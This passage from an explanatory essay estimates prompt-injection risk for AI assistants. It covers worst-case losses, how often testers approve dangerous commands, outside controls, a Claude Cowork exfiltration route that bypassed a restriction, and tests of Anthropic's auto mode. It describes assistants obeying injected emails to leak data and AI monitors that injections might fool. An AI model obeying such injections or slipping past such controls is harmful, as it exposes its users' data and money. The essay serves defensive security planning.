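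Human approval has the same problem. A third version of the assistant could write emails and wait for the clerk to press "send", which the Rule of Two allows. Meta says following its framework reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically", but admits that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

Willison describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers who were using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. According to Anthropic, auto mode, a setting in which software handles these approvals, would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. Anthropic was making auto mode the default at the time. Clerks checking emails may be more careful than developers checking commands, but if they refused at the same rate, they would approve 86 per cent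 of the harmful emails. An assessor who assumes the worst should give this version the same $1.56 million as the first.

### What a worst case can decide

Impact alone is a good basis for choosing permissions. Permission to send email adds $1.5 million to the worst loss, while permission to delete messages adds very little if the company keeps backups. A team can make this comparison in an afternoon and doesn't have to repeat it each time the developer updates the model.

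Scoring impact alone can also justify refusing a deployment. David C writes that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can pay invoices from an account holding $5 million could bankrupt a small company. That company should refuse it even if 200 test attacks have all failed. The assistant might be acceptable if the bank limited its payments to $1,000 a day.

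Impact scores alone can't determine which of two systems to fix first if both have the same worst-case loss. Suppose the sales and purchasing departments both use the assistant that can send email, and each could lose $1.56 million. The sales address is on the company's website, while the purchasing mailbox accepts email from only 20 known suppliers. Most security teams would start with sales because attackers can reach it more easily, which makes an attack more likely.

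An insurer cannot set a premium from the worst case alone. If the chance of losing $1.5 million is 1 per cent a year, the insurer has to charge $15,000 a year just to cover expected claims. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it needs only $1,500. The worst loss, which helps set the policy's maximum payment, is the same in both cases.

Finally, the company may want to know whether a useful function is worth its risk. Suppose that letting the assistant send email saves $30,000 of staff time a year. If every harmful event cost the full $1.5 million, the function would break even at

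30,000 ÷ 1,500,000 = 0.02 events a year, or one every 50 years

The impact gives the company this threshold, but it needs an estimate of frequency to know whether the assistant is above or below it. Even an estimate with ranges may not show this. For the invented company in the annual estimate, the range was 0.0005 to 0.096 events a year, which includes the threshold.

OpenAI's advice on Lockdown Mode depends partly on likelihood. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode isn't for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. He recommends it for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. The data mostly affects the impact, but who someone is also affects how likely they are to be targeted.

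### Estimating the controls outside the model

A company that won't estimate the model's behaviour can still estimate how often its other controls fail. A block on outgoing email works the same way however the attacker words the injection, so rewording doesn't help. Suppose the company checks 400 assistants and finds four on which an administrator has left sending switched on by mistake. If it assumes that every assistant receives a malicious email each year and obeys it, the chance of a leak from a given assistant is about 1 per cent a year. The expected loss from leaks is then

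0.01 × $1,500,000 = $15,000 a year

This calculation doesn't need an obedience rate. It also doesn't matter much whether each assistant receives one malicious email or 60, because an assistant is exposed to all of them if its setting is wrong and to none if it is right. With only four faults found, the true share could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of roughly $4,000 to $38,000.

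The check's main weakness is that it finds only the faults it looks for. In the Claude Cowork case, the restriction worked as designed, but the researchers found a route its designers had missed. A check of the settings would have found nothing wrong. Attackers can therefore also adapt to controls outside the model. Still, developers can often close such a route completely once they know about it. Willison says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft flaws he had listed by June 2025, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

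The reply is weaker for controls that are AI systems, because an injection might fool them too. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of Anthropic's recent models. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4 per cent if all 720 attacks were independent, but 4.1 per cent if only the 72 scenarios were. Willison would love to believe the problem is solved, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts, for example, that any version of auto mode could stop instructions that tell a coding agent to run an ordinary-looking package that secretly steals data. He still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

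Controls outside the model can also help count attacks. David C recommends logging an assistant's tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed calls may reveal the early attempts. If the company's block records each email it stops, the log will include cases in which the model obeyed an injection, but someone would have to separate these from the model's ordinary mistakes. The log would also miss false answers and any attempts the attacker made on another copy of the model.
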